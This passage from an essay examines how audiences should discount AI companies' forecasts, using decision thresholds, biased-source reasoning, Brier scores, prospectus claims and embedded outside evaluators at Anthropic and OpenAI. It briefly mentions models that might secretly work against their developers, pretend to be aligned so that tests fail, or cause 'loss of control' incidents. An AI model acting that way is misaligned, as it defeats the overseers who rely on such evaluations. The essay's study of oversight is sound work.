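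Suppose a college that trains programmers can prepare new courses now for $1 million. If AI takes over the software engineer's whole job within three years and the college isn't ready, it will lose $20 million. The threshold for preparing is therefore a probability of 1/20, or 5 percent. In the yes-or-no model, after hearing the executive's forecast, an audience that fully trusts her puts the probability at 50 percent, and an audience that gives her a 10 percent chance of being an honest reporter puts it at 21 percent. The college should prepare the courses in both cases, because the expected loss from doing nothing is $10 million at 50 percent and $4.2 million at 21 percent.

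The college should have started before she spoke, since its own estimate was already 20 percent. Even if she had forecast that the capability would not arrive in time, the estimate would have been about 6 percent, just above the threshold, so her honesty does not affect what the trustees ought to do.

The discount matters when the threshold falls between the two estimates.

| Loss that $1 million would prevent | Threshold | At 50% | At 21% |
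|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | Prepare | Prepare |
| $3 million | 33% | Prepare | Wait |
| $1.5 million | 67% | Wait | Wait |

With $3 million at risk, the college should act on her forecast only if it thinks she is at least 71 percent likely to be an honest reporter. The discount also affects how much to spend. To prevent a $20 million loss, the college could reasonably pay up to $10 million if it puts the chance of that loss at 50 percent, but only $4.2 million if it puts the chance at 21 percent.

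These figures apply only if the courses would prevent the whole loss and the college must decide now. If the courses would prevent only half of the $20 million loss, the threshold doubles to 10 percent. If the college loses little by waiting a year, it may learn enough in that time to avoid wasting its money.

### Alarms with enormous stakes

A promoter can exploit this rule by claiming that a disaster would be bigger, without having to make it sound more likely. If somebody warns of a loss a million times larger than the cost of preventing it, the threshold is one in a million, and few people could honestly claim to be that sure the warning is wrong.

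But a worthless alarm gives the audience no reason to think a disaster is more likely, however high the stakes. If the audience gives a speaker a 1 percent chance of being an honest reporter, her alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1.006, which barely changes the odds of a disaster. The audience should then take the precaution only if it would have taken it, or come very close, without hearing her. Her claim also includes the size of the loss, so the audience should estimate that independently.

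This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may give a one-in-a-million chance to many disasters that nobody has evidence for, and taking a precaution against each would bankrupt them. The rule can also support opposite actions, for example if one person warns that AI will kill everyone and another warns that slowing it down will cause millions of deaths by delaying new medicines. An audience with limited money has to compare precautions, including the harm that each might do. It could reasonably take cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report accidents, on weak evidence, and ask for the warning to be checked before paying for expensive ones.

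Checking is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the college would lose $3 million, so its threshold is 33 percent, and it half trusts the executive. If she said yes, its estimate would rise to 27 percent, and if she said no, it would fall to 6 percent. The college should wait either way, so her forecast is worth nothing to it. With a test that it can repeat for itself and that is right 80 percent of the time, its estimate would rise to 50 percent after a yes and fall to 6 percent after a no. Acting on the result would cut the college's expected cost from $600,000 to $440,000, so it should pay up to $160,000 for the test. If it stood to lose $20 million, it should pay nothing for the test, because it would prepare the courses whatever the result.

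### What a biased source is unlikely to fake

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Bounded Distrust* that people can learn a lot from a source they distrust if they know which falsehoods it avoids. A liberal who distrusts Fox News would still believe its live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. Fox may slant its coverage, but inventing a shooting would cause a scandal far worse than the usual complaints. Alexander's example from the other side of politics is a Washington Post article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx. Most of its statements were literally true but misleading. The reporter called it nearly guaranteed that Lincoln regularly read Marx, on the evidence that Lincoln read a newspaper in which Marx had published.

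AI companies' claims differ in a similar way. Faking a score on a public test is risky because rivals and customers can repeat the test, but they have no such check on a forecast that something will happen "within three years".

Suppose a company knows whether its system passed a test. The audience thinks a pass is 20 percent likely and that the company is equally likely to be honest or a promoter. If a promoter would always claim a pass, the company's claim raises the estimate only to 33 percent. If fear of exposure would prevent nine in ten of a promoter's false claims, the claim raises the estimate to 83 percent, even if the audience thinks no better of the company.

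Outsiders can't check some statements that a company makes about itself, though, such as Amodei's claim that his forecast about code had come true at Anthropic.

Alexander says learning a source's limits is a hard skill, and people who lack it may be safer trusting nothing than trusting everything. In *On Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the main idea but calls the skill difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it. For example, if investors start to trust test scores because companies rarely fake them, companies have more to gain by faking them.

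### Two scores for one model

The audience should ask how a test score was produced, even when nobody has faked it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests models on small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's new model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing how much of its earlier work the model keeps available.

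OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair comparison with other companies' models. That is still about twice the best score the foundation had reported in July, 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A customer who will use OpenAI's software anyway may care more about the 99.9 percent score. But a sceptic who simply discounted that score because OpenAI was promoting itself would have been guessing at a difference the foundation had already measured.

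Neither score shows when AI will do an engineer's whole job. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Anyone who uses a test score to predict a date has to forecast how performance on the test relates to performance at work, and repeating the test doesn't check that forecast.

### Silence and opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts showed how an audience can learn from what an interested party leaves out, provided the party can prove what it says. Suppose a company knows its score on a test, from 0 to 100, and can either prove it or stay silent. If the audience assumed that silent companies scored 50 on average, every company with a higher score would publish. The companies still silent would then average 25, so those that scored more than 25 would publish too. This continues until only a company that scored zero has no reason to publish. A sceptical audience should therefore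 assume the worst about anything the company could have shown but didn't.

That advice works only if the company cannot lie outright, and if the audience knows that the company has the information and what the company wants people to believe. Silence is much weaker evidence of a bad result when it could have an innocent explanation. If all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and there is a 50 percent chance that the company never ran the test, the audience should treat silence as a score of about 41. Companies with lower scores can then benefit from staying silent, because the audience cannot distinguish them from companies that never ran the test.

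An audience that doesn't reason this way needs somebody with an opposing interest and access to the facts. Roughly, it is safe if every time it is about to make a mistake, at least one party would prefer the correct decision and can prove the facts the audience is missing. Rival AI companies may meet this condition on test results, but they mostly don't on whether powerful AI is near, so opposition on that question has to come from people such as insurers, investors who bet against AI shares, and plaintiffs.

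California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Bonta wants to win the case, so his count deserves some discount too. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a journalist would never see, and OpenAI has a strong reason to correct his mistakes.

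### Forecasts that cost something to get wrong

An audience can also ask developers for forecasts that specify an event, a date, a probability and who will judge the outcome. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, penalises each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the executive privately thinks that a capability has a 50 percent chance of arriving on time. If she says 50 percent, her penalty will be 0.25 whatever happens. If she says 90 percent, it will be 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong, or 0.41 on average. Her expected penalty is lowest if she states the probability she believes.

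The Brier score also penalises a forecaster for hiding known differences between projects, which calibration tests miss. The developer in an earlier example gave all twenty of its projects a 60 percent chance of success, although it knew that ten had a 90 percent chance and ten had a 30 percent chance. Its average penalty would be 0.24, compared with 0.15 if it had reported the chances it knew. The audience would notice the concealment only if someone with similar knowledge had forecast the same projects and scored better.

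A poor score may not bother an executive with a company to sell. A bet, like the one between Marcus and Brundage, also puts money at stake. Suppose a bet pays her $2 million if the capability arrives on time and costs her $1 million if it doesn't. She expects to profit only if she thinks the probability is above one third. If she privately thinks it is 20 percent, she expects to lose $400,000, but she might gladly pay that for publicity that helps her company raise billions. A bet is good evidence of what she believes only if the stake is large compared with what she gains by being believed.

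Companies make much larger bets by spending money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitment is strong evidence that Anthropic expects demand for AI to grow enormously, and weaker evidence that it expects AGI by a particular date. Outside investors also bear much of the risk, and some of them, including Nvidia and Broadcom, make AI chips.

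Companies can also face lawsuits over false statements in a share prospectus. US law protects many corporate forecasts that turn out wrong, but not those made in an initial public offering. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes one forecast from Anthropic's prospectus: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates". Anthropic concedes very little here, because its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and repeating that growth would bring in more than $400 billion over the same months of 2027.

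The threat of a lawsuit makes companies more cautious in a prospectus, so the bold claims that remain are more informative. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan in the filing is recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals without it. A company would be taking a legal risk if it told investors this without believing it.

A prospectus is not simply a more honest version of what a company says elsewhere, though. In September, Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to take over the entire internet. A month later, Anthropic told investors that AI might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and that this "could adversely affect our business" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). thezvi thought the company played down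 the danger quite a lot in the filing. We can't tell from the difference in tone whether Amodei exaggerates in public or the lawyers wanted Anthropic to sound like a normal company.

### Letting outsiders see the evidence

According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders have independently tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Tests of a finished model, such as the UK institute's tests of Mythos, show what it can do, but not how the company trained it or what employees noticed in the process. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

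Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one group. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This helps with the problem of silence, because readers will know that something is missing and what an informed outsider thinks of the reason.

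Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators:

- enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be well aligned
- financial and operational independence from the company
- access to how the company trains its models and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners. METR says on its page *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has some reason not to offend the company.

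Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. That rule would also have disqualified the underwriters whose analysts recommended their own clients' shares.

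The yes-or-no model also applies to evaluators. If there is a 50 percent chance that an evaluator would approve anything its client shows it, and its evidence is otherwise as good as an honest executive's, its approval deserves no more weight than a half-trusted executive's word, though its criticism should count in full.

OpenAI has so far offered less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

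| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run, though OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second assessment |
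| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to find faults during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomed the agreements but said that they fell well short of Altman's promise, partly because nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can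 choose which employees some evaluators speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as it disclosed, but Apollo described this restriction in its own announcement.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about talking to evaluators, who need employees to point out what outsiders would otherwise miss.

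Evaluators also need time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. The team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside access has already provided evidence about AI progress that readers could not have obtained by discounting Anthropic's claims. On 5 November, METR published a study of the company that had begun before the embedded arrangement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's own help explained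 much of the increase.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. He was surprised that others were surprised, because people inside AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Readers who dismissed those statements as marketing would have been further from METR's estimate than readers who believed them.

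But outsiders can't check all of METR's work, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a plausible reason for the redactions, so readers shouldn't assume the worst about what is missing, as they might if Anthropic had given no reason.

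METR's estimate also leaves dates quite uncertain, because its range for the acceleration was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that would have taken two years at the old pace would take about a year at METR's central estimate, but could take from 8 to 18 months. These figures assume that the new pace continues, and METR thought it could increase further.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny. How useful the audits are will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors and on what the auditors can publish. An auditor with good access could compare a company's public timeline with the one in its internal plans. If the two matched, the audience could stop discounting the timeline for dishonesty, but it would still have to judge how well anyone at the company can foresee the next three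 years.
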